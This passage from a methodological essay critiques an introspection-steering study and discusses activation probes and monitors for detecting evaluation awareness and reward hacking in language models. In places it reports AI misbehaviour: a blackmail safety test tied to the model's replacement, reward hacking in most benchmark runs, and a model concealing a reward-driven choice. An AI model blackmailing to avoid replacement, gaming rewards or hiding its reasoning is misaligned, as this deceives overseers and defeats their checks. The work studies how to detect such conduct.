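Length seems to be only part of the problem, because the count of a common word like "the" should follow length fairly closely, and its correlation with autocorrelation was below 0.32. If length correlated at 0.3 with autocorrelation and at 0.7 with the "loop" count, controlling for length would reduce the correlation between the "loop" count and autocorrelation from 0.44 to 0.34, which would still be significant ($p \approx 0.02$).

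The word "pull" is a more serious problem. Its count correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop". Dadfar excuses it as a word that belongs to the method and tracks the output's dynamics by design. But a list that keeps repeating one template could have both similar hidden states from token to token and more "loop" words. The paper does not report how strongly the "pull" and "loop" counts correlate with each other. If they correlate at 0.7, controlling for "pull" reduces the "loop" correlation to 0.24 ($p \approx 0.09$). If they correlate at 0.3, the "loop" correlation is still 0.37 ($p \approx 0.01$).

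Across ten common words and five measurements, 16 of 50 tests were significant at 0.05, where chance would give 2.5. Dadfar attributes the excess to spectral power, which grows with length. But if spectral power is one measurement here, rather than several frequency bands, it can account for at most ten of the 16 results, one per word. At least six would then come from the other four measurements, where chance would give two.

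Length is a much weaker explanation for Qwen. After Dadfar divided spectral power by the number of tokens, the correlations for common words were all below 0.13, but "mirror" still correlated with low-frequency power at 0.60 and "expand" at 0.59.

The descriptive control also differed in format, with essays on several subjects where self-examination had produced numbered lists in answer to one question. A crossed design would add numbered pulls about roller coasters and essays about the model itself. Dadfar had already written a suitable prompt, the forest prompt, but used it only on closed models.

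*Replication Data* (2026), a replication study published on 20 March, reports that the correspondence between words and activations does not hold after correcting for length or when tested on other models. The study reproduced some regularities, such as repeating cycles and a narrowing vocabulary, but attributes them to long generation in general. Its summary gives no effect sizes, so it does not show how clearly the correspondence failed these tests. The study's data and code are public. Its conclusion is consistent with the explanation that repetitive lists raise both the word counts and the autocorrelation.

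### Testing the difference between two correlations

Dadfar's claim that "loop" tracks autocorrelation only during self-examination requires the correlation to be higher there than in descriptions. The evidence is that the correlation is significant in self-examination (0.44, $p = 0.002$) but not in descriptions (0.05, $p = 0.82$), which does not establish that the two correlations differ. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* illustrates this error with two groups of 20 people whose correlations are almost identical but fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

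The error is widespread. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles and found that 111 had tested an effect separately in males and females and treated the differing $p$-values as evidence of a sex difference. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* calls it "malpractice" to compare correlations this way.

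The correct test compares the correlations directly. For two separate sets of runs, it has two steps. First, Fisher's transformation converts each correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$:

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

Then the difference is divided by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{f(r_1) - f(r_2)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1-3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2-3}}}$$

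For "loop", the transformed values are 0.472 and 0.050, and the standard error is $\sqrt{1/47 + 1/22} = 0.258$, so $z = 1.63$ and $p = 0.10$. The same calculation for all five pairs with a published descriptive figure gives:

| Model, words and measurement | Self-examination ($n = 50$) | Description ($n = 25$) | $z$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, "loop" and autocorrelation | 0.44 | 0.05 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
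| Llama, "surge" and maximum norm | 0.44 | 0.60 | −0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, "mirror" and low-frequency power | 0.62 | −0.09 | 3.16 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "expand" and low-frequency power | 0.58 | −0.14 | 3.11 | 0.002 |
| Qwen, "resonance" and maximum norm | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

The differences for "mirror" and "expand" hold, but those for "loop" and "resonance" are not established. The correlation for "expand" in self-examination falls to 0.30 when computed on ranks, so that result depends heavily on a few extreme runs. Using 0.30 and leaving the descriptive figure unchanged gives a $z$ of only 1.74. The correlation for "mirror" stays at 0.57 on ranks, which makes it the most secure result in the paper.

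The test does not show that "loop" behaves the same way in both settings either. Its descriptive correlation is 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.44. Dadfar treats this as a clear null because 25 runs have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.53. But 25 runs would miss a true correlation of 0.44 about 40% of the time. If the true correlations are 0.44 and 0.05, a researcher would need about 91 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

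The 25 descriptive texts also came in five groups, one per subject. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns that pooling groups with different averages can create a correlation that exists in none of them. Texts about electrical surges had an average maximum norm of 3.04, compared with 2.59 for texts about crowds, so differences between subjects may explain part of the 0.60 correlation for "surge". They could also hide a correlation for "loop". Subtracting each subject's averages from its texts' values before computing the correlation would remove both problems.

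Comparing "loop" with "pull" requires a different test, because both correlations come from the same 50 runs and use the same autocorrelation values. Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *cocor*, a free software package for comparing correlations, distinguish three cases. The correlations may come from separate groups, from one group with a variable in common, or from one group with no variable in common. "Loop" and "pull" have autocorrelation in common. One suitable test is Williams's $t$, with $n-3$ degrees of freedom:

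$$t = (r_{am}-r_{bm})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{ab})}{2\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}\,D + \bar{r}^{\,2}(1-r_{ab})^3}}$$

$$D = 1 - r_{am}^2 - r_{bm}^2 - r_{ab}^2 + 2\,r_{am}r_{bm}r_{ab}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two word counts, $m$ is the measurement and $\bar{r}$ is the average of $r_{am}$ and $r_{bm}$. The correlation between the counts, $r_{ab}$, is not reported, but it makes little difference to the conclusion. The $p$-value is about 0.69 if $r_{ab}$ is 0.7 and 0.34 if it is 0.95. Dadfar is right that no common word exceeded "loop", but its lead over "pull" could easily be due to chance.

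### Nine tests or many more

Dadfar corrected nine tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, and all nine remained significant. Dadfar calls the tests pre-specified but not preregistered, and says the word groups came from the closed models before any activation data existed. But the methods section defines the groups by clustering words that appeared in runs of the open models.

The paper also mentions pairings outside the nine, such as "pulse" with low-frequency power and "void" with sparsity. Five or six measurements for each of Llama's five word groups allow 25 to 30 pairings, and Qwen's three groups add 15 to 18. With 25 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.002, which is also the reported $p$ for "loop". With 30 tests, "loop" narrowly misses the threshold, and its rank-based $p$ of 0.009 is too high in either case. "Mirror" would pass a correction for all 48 pairings, even with its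 rank-based $p$.

Two of the nine tests nearly duplicate each other. In one, Dadfar correlated norm variability with the count of "shimmer" words in steered runs. In the other, Dadfar correlated the changes in these two measures between an unsteered run and a steered one. "Shimmer" words were almost absent without steering, so the change in the count nearly equals the count itself. All 70 pairs came from one model answering one question, although Dadfar argues that pairing the runs controls for individual differences.

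The choice of layer for Qwen is also unclear. Dadfar reports choosing layer 8 from a sweep over layers that measured changes in introspective density. But Dadfar also says that no one had built a direction for Qwen or steered it, so we can't tell what the sweep changed.

### A direction made from one word

Using the same word in both conditions was a sensible choice, because most of what represents "glint" itself cancels in the subtraction. The direction was also stable. Hidden states at "glint" had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one another in self-examination, 0.97 in description and 0.53 across the two. If the states have equal length, two directions built from separate pairs of contexts would have a cosine of about

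$$\frac{0.96 + 0.97 - 2 \times 0.53}{2 - 2 \times 0.53} = 0.93$$

A more serious weakness than noise is therefore that the contexts may differ in much more than self-reference, including tone, format and surrounding vocabulary, and one word is not enough to tell which difference the direction represents.

The 40 new prompts do not settle this, because introspective and non-introspective prompts also use different words. The one prompt that fell between the groups asked about CPU architecture, and Dadfar attributes its high projection to frequent use of the word "processing". This suggests that the direction responds to vocabulary. An input-only baseline on the same prompts would show how much of the $d$ of 4.27 comes from word choice.

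Introspective prompts also projected 2.4 times as high, on average, as deflationary ones. Both kinds ask the model to examine itself, so a direction for self-examination should respond to both. Dadfar interprets the difference as a graded response, but the direction may represent the language of inner experience instead. *As a Language Model* (2026) supports a similar interpretation of the disclaimers that models often give about being a language model. It treats these as a register, or style of speaking, that a chat template can switch on and steering can reproduce. It advises caution about treating such a style as evidence of an inner life when the template largely determines whether it appears.

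Dadfar built the direction at the last layer but added it at layer 5 of 80 in the larger Llama and layer 2 of 32 in the smaller one. A last-layer hidden state determines the next token, so the difference at "glint" may largely reflect which words tend to follow it in a list of introspective observations. Layer 5 doesn't necessarily represent information in the same way as the last layer.

### Distance from refusal

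The direction has a cosine of 0.063 with the refusal direction in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Dadfar concludes that the two are independent. At a width of 8,192, isotropic random directions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.011. By that standard, 0.063 is about 5.7 standard deviations from zero and larger than expected by chance. But if the effective dimension were 50, the standard deviation would be 0.14 and the overlap would be consistent with chance. Deciding which standard applies would require the range of cosines for unrelated concepts. In the smaller model the cosine was −0.026, which is consistent with chance by either standard.

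Refusal may also be the wrong direction to compare with Dadfar's. Lu and colleagues found that when a conversation turns to the nature of AI, hidden states move away from the assistant's usual position along the Assistant Axis. Dadfar cites their work as consistent with the prompts' effect. The axis points towards the usual position, so a strongly negative cosine between it and Dadfar's direction would suggest that Dadfar had found this known change of persona.

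Dadfar also gave the steered model three harmful prompts, and it refused all three. If the true failure rate were $f$, the chance of three refusals would be $(1-f)^3$. This stays above 5% until $f$ reaches 63%, so the test can't rule out failure rates up to 63%. Dadfar says a larger evaluation is needed, but in the discussion still treats refusal as preserved. About 300 refusals without a failure would lower the upper limit to 1%.

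### Steering and its controls

Steering raised the density of introspective words in the larger Llama from 13.84 to 16.59 under the neutral prompt ($d = 0.62$) and from 10.50 to 13.55 under the deflationary one ($d = 0.70$). The density of mechanical words hardly changed. On three unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, stronger steering produced at most two introspective words in total, so the direction does not insert such words into every text.

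The results for the smaller model contain an error that does not affect the conclusion. Dadfar reports a $d$ of 0.53 with $p = 0.046$ under the neutral prompt and a $d$ of 0.42 with $p = 0.010$ under the deflationary one, and attributes the smaller $p$-value to less variable data. But $d$ already accounts for variability. With 50 runs per condition, the $p$-values should be about 0.009 and 0.04 respectively, so the two may have been swapped.

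It is less clear whether the effect is specific to this direction. Dadfar chose the layer where steering raised introspective density most, and a fair control direction would need the same search. In the smaller model, Dadfar compared the direction with five random ones, and only the real direction produced first-person descriptions of experience. But with five random draws, $p$ cannot fall below $1/6$, or about 0.17. Dadfar reports no control direction computed from shuffled labels.

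The edit was probably large. If the direction has unit length, a strength of 2.6 adds a vector of length 2.6 to every hidden state. That is about as long as the longest hidden states the model normally produces at that layer, which averaged 2.59 to 3.04 in descriptive texts in the two subjects Dadfar reports. Nine of the 50 steered runs with the neutral prompt fell into repetitive loops, and Dadfar left them out of the main analysis. Subtracting the direction made the text incoherent rather than less introspective, which is hard to reconcile with the direction being a simple scale from description to self-examination.

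Steered outputs also contained the word used to build the direction and two close relatives ("glint", "glimmer" and "flicker"). A recount without such words would show whether steering encouraged introspection in general or mainly their use.

The same family creates a problem for "shimmer", whose group includes "flicker" and "glimmer". Dadfar argues that steering makes activations more variable and that the model then reports this as shimmering. But adding a fixed vector changes the lengths of hidden states by arithmetic:

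$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,(h \cdot v) + \alpha^2$$

Two hidden states of length 2 with projections of 1 and −1 would have lengths of 3.9 and 2.3 after an edit of strength 2.5. If words related to "glint" have unusual projections onto the "glint" direction, runs with more of them will show more variable norms because of the edit itself. This applies if Dadfar recorded the hidden states after the edit, and subtracting $\alpha v$ before measuring would remove the effect. Dadfar also lists "shimmer" among the correspondences that vanish in descriptions, but reports no value for it there.

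Dadfar also proposes a "permission gate" that controls how much introspective content reaches the output, partly because changing the prompt had about twice the effect of steering ($d = -1.17$ against 0.59). The ratio means little, because the effect of steering depends on the strength Dadfar chose. The paper also doesn't test for a switch into a separate mode. All its correlations compare whole runs, and Dadfar suggests that future work check whether autocorrelation rises in the parts of a run where "loop" appears.

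### What the evidence supports

Several of the open questions need no new model runs, because Dadfar published the word counts, measurements, outputs and direction files.

| Claim | Verdict | Cheapest experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction separates introspective prompts from others | Supported for the 40 prompts tested | New prompts with matched vocabulary would test how far it extends |
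| The direction marks self-examination | Not established | Project first-person and third-person texts about the same computing topics, and run an input-only baseline |
| Adding the direction raises introspective vocabulary in Llama | Supported | A recount of the published outputs without "glint" and its relatives would show how broad the effect is |
| The steering effect is specific to this direction | Not established | Steer with 99 shuffled-label directions, using the same edit size and search over layers |
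| "Loop" tracks autocorrelation beyond length and repetition | Not established, and a replication reports failure | Recompute the correlation from the published data, controlling for token count and "pull" |
| "Loop" tracks autocorrelation only in self-examination | Not established | Collect about 91 runs each of numbered pulls about the model and about roller coasters |
| "Mirror" tracks low-frequency power more in Qwen's self-examination than in its descriptions | Supported for these two sets of texts | Numbered pulls about lakes and glass would show whether format explains it |
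| "Shimmer" reports a change in activations | Not established | Subtract the steering vector before measuring norms, then steer descriptive texts as a control |
| The direction is separate from refusal | Not established | Compare the cosine with a band from unrelated concepts |
| Steering leaves refusal intact | Not established | Run 300 harmful prompts with and without steering |
| The model enters a separate mode | Not tested | Run a change-point test on projections within single runs, with and without a change of subject |

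## From a validated shift to a safety claim

Suppose the researcher's "being tested" direction passes every check. The gap of 0.6 recurs on new pairs and holds up against matched controls and shuffled labels, and replacing the projection changes the output more than control edits of equal size do. She could say that the model represents something close to "this is a test" at layer 20 and uses it. A developer deciding whether to trust the model's test results would also need evidence that the state changes behaviour that matters, evidence that the reading works on text unlike her prompts, and a known error rate.

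Demand for activation readings is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards present-day safety work. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, monitoring their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This trend makes activation readings more valuable but harder to check, because a researcher can compare them with written reasoning only where that reasoning mentions the state.

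### Linking the state to behaviour

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that the engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that turns the model's hidden states into text. One of the tool's descriptions from this run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

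The model may have declined to blackmail because it suspected a test, or it might have declined anyway. The activation reading alone is consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them requires lowering the suspicion and measuring how often the model then blackmails.

The size of the effect matters too. Suppose the researcher's model refuses 95% of harmful requests in evaluations and 85% in ordinary use. The researcher replaces each evaluation prompt's projection with that of its matched user prompt, and refusals fall from 95% to 93%. The edit then accounts for two of the ten percentage points, so the state is real and causal, but most of the difference in behaviour comes from something else.

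Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a link in a toy setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, under a system prompt that said even numbers earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its hidden states did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into hidden states and added the difference at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had a weaker effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so it probably changed what the model took the reward to be. However, the original behaviour varied with the size of the reward and did not seem to recur on the public version of the model.

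### How often an alarm is right

A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how rare the state is. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains the state, and that a probe detects 90% of those and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Of 100,000 transcripts, 100 contain the state, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general,

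$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of transcripts with the state, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. With $D$ at 90%, the share of alarms that are right is:

| Transcripts with the state | $F$ = 1% | $F$ = 0.1% | $F$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |

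A precision of 8% can still be useful. A flagged transcript is about 80 times as likely as an average one to contain the state, so a probe that takes little compute can select transcripts for a more demanding check. But the number of false alarms may be a problem. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, mentions an Anthropic investigation that involved 481 million transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that many transcripts would produce about 4.8 million false alarms.

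AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false-alarm rates. The AUROC of Fomin's probes for malicious prompts, for example, fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on datasets left out of training. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms detects 92% of cases at the first AUROC and only 34% at the second. With a $d$ of 0.6, the researcher would detect 4%.

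Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no alarms on 100 clean transcripts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. She would need about 3,000 clean transcripts without an alarm to lower that limit to 0.1%. If the state is rare in ordinary use, she can run the probe on ordinary conversations and count every alarm as false. This slightly overstates the rate (1.09% instead of 1% in the example), which is safer than understating it. She should also count alarms per transcript, not per token. A probe that is wrong on 0.1% of tokens will flag about 5% of transcripts if she checks 50 tokens in each and the errors are independent.

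The detection rate is harder to measure, because it requires transcripts known to contain the state. There are no ground-truth labels for a state such as suspecting a test.

### Corroborating a reading

When there is no right answer to compare with, researchers can check a reading against other evidence. In the example above, if a second check with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the chance that the alarm is right would rise from 8% to 89%, but only if the two checks make independent errors. Two probes trained on the same prompts probably share many mistakes, so agreement between them would raise that chance much less.

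Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, which has two parts that both start as copies of the model under study. One turns a hidden state into a short text, and the other reconstructs the hidden state from that text alone. The trained versions recover 60% to 80% of the variance. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require the text to be true, and the descriptions often contain false claims about the prompt. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

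To measure unspoken suspicion of a test in Opus 4.6, they described the hidden states at 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses. A grader model then looked for references to a test, and one reference was enough to count the transcript. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. They then tried three manipulations that should change how strongly the model suspects a test:

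| Manipulation | Expected change in readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or away from "being tested" | Higher or lower | As expected in both directions on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

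In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model's text never mentioned a test. The readings therefore contain information that the text does not, and they generally moved as expected.

However, they agree only in direction. The 4% comes from two of 50 coding sessions, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation slightly above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary use. Both sessions were about designing evaluations, which suggests that the tool detected the topic.

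The manipulations also have weaknesses. Steering towards "being tested" adds that concept at every layer, including the one the tool reads, so more mentions of testing are almost guaranteed. Steering away is better evidence, because mentions can fall only if there were some before steering. Evaluations and real use also differ in format, which was the problem with Devbunova's first probe. The grader counted remarks such as "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, but a model could recognise a benchmark's format without expecting anyone to grade its answer. Rewriting the prompts did not fully separate recognising the format from recognising a test, because it removed exam features such as lettered options. A cleaner comparison would keep the format fixed and change only whether the prompt is a test.

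A low reading is weak evidence that the state is absent. On the blackmail evaluation, the tool detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in its own text, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. It detected none even at tokens next to the passage where the model said it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not treating it as the probability that the model suspects a test.

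Their most convincing corroboration came from the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model used it, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Meaningless descriptions would have been very unlikely to lead them to those examples.

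### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted, such as by copying a remembered solution or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire tested three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It also used simple synthetic code examples to compute a difference-in-means direction in the models' hidden states that accompanies reward hacking. According to Goodfire, probes for this signal catch cases that a language model reading the written reasoning misses, and they generalise well beyond their training data.

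To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-conversion system that cheated by hiding information in its output. Neither resembles the synthetic code, so the direction seems to represent something as general as gaming a measure. But a model reading these texts is not cheating, so a monitor built on the direction might flag an honest conversation about cheating, just as Anthropic's tool flagged conversations about designing evaluations. For a monitor, it is enough that the model represents cheating while it cheats, which is a weaker claim than the title's "know".

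Hacking is so common in these benchmarks that a monitor flagging every run would be right 50% to 96% of the time. Precision measured on them would therefore not carry over to a setting where hacking is rare. Detection and false-alarm rates carry over better, provided that hacks in the new setting resemble those in the benchmarks and the benchmarks' honest runs resemble ordinary work.

### Asking the model

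The model's own report is another possible check. The question reveals the test, so the researcher should ask it in a separate copy of the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also mention that a model answering afterwards can draw new conclusions from the whole transcript and may not answer honestly.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey tested whether such reports depend on internal states. He used concept injection, which means adding a vector for a word such as "bread" to the model's hidden states, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Production models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Random vectors had no effect until they were four times as strong, and the model then detected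 only 9 of 100.

An injection could also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no" and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) did find an increase in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on questions about an injected thought and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases correlated at 0.999. The detection accuracy of 97.3% for the strongest injection at the earliest layer was therefore an artefact. The paper counted any rise from the model's usual preference as a detection, and the average score still favoured "NO" by 0.77 after the rise.

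The same model did well on questions that a general bias towards "yes" would not help it answer. It was up to 88% accurate at identifying which of ten sentences contained the injection, and up to 83% accurate at identifying the stronger of two injections. It could do both only when the injections were in early layers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models to choose among ten positions or "none". They found one small group of attention heads that affects whether the model reports a change, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select the position. Restoring the first group's normal output suppressed the reports, so the reports depend on what happens inside the model.

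However, they were not reliable. Without an injection, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the positions were labelled A to J in order, but only 13% of the time when they were labelled with shuffled digits.

These results are compatible with Singh and colleagues' view that models detect a generic anomaly. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change and does not merely translate it into words. The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. For a safety check, the model would have to identify the particular state, such as suspecting that it is being tested, rather than just notice that something is unusual.

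Lindsey's result has not carried over to every large model. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials and no false positives in 80, and tentatively concludes that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training. *Introspection or entropy?* examines whether injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" only to the introspection question or to unrelated questions too, and concludes that current open models do not meet its criteria for introspection. Commenters on the failed replication agreed that a decisive test would have to use Claude, so only Anthropic could run it.

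A model's activations may also show that it detected an injection it denies. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that denied injections in its answers. The logit lens, a method that converts intermediate hidden states into word predictions, showed clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection might work raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. A model may therefore fail a self-report test because of how it was prompted.

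A model's self-reports can change even when its task stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 an impossible task and required them to rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every action. They could use a tool that was described as resetting their "processing state" but did nothing. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used it, and fell less after they used a neutral tool. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were explicitly told to ignore the tool's language.

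Szeider attributes the drop mainly to the tool's description, since the description had the full effect even when the tool's response was neutral. But the description also invited models to use the tool when they noticed "elevated processing strain". If they called it when their ratings were unusually high, the next rating would tend to be lower anyway. Forcing the call at random moments would remove this problem. Szeider also notes that the ratings might accurately track an internal state that the description changed. In either case, the ratings are a poor guide to how the task is going.

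In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of work on concept injection and reran existing experiments on many models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. He leaves open whether the strongest closed models differ, but puts the burden of proof on researchers with access to them.

Self-reports are useful mainly as a source of hypotheses, and as weak support when they pass controls. As one control, the researcher could replace the projection and ask "Is this a test?" in one copy of the conversation and "Is this ordinary use?" in another. A general push towards "yes" would make "yes" more likely for both questions, while a change in whether the model represents the conversation as a test should make it more likely for one and less likely for the other.

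### Wording and disclosure

The wording should match the evidence. For the researcher's direction, with invented figures, it might look like this:

| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that claims too much |
|---|---|---|
| A gap on new prompt pairs | "Layer-20 projections are higher when the prompt mentions an evaluation" | "The model knows when it is being tested" |
| The gap survives controls and nulls | "The direction separates evaluation prompts from matched user prompts" | "This is the model's evaluation-awareness direction" |
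| Projections form two lasting groups | "The projection jumps to a second level and stays there after we remove the cue" | "The model has a hidden test persona" |
| Edits beat control edits of equal size | "Replacing the projection lowers refusals on these prompts by 2 points" | "The model refuses because it thinks someone is watching" |
| Self-reports agree | "Answers about testing changed with the projection, and answers to control questions did not" | "The model is aware of its own state" |
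| Error rates on realistic text | "The probe flagged 5 of 5,000 user conversations and 270 of 300 staged tests" | "The probe catches models that behave differently under test" |

Even an accurately worded claim can go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 more recent models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. Those findings mostly concern behaviour, but there is little reason to expect a finding about a direction in one model's hidden states to last longer.

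A report of an internal state change should disclose:

- the exact model version and the date of the runs
- the site, the recipe for the direction and the prompts behind it
- every layer, position, direction and metric that the researchers tried, and which choices they fixed before opening the test split
- the result for each control condition and each null
- the size of each edit and of its control
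- detection and false-alarm rates per transcript, with the counts behind them and an estimate of how common the state is in real use
- every independent check, including any that disagreed
- the data and code, or the reason for withholding them
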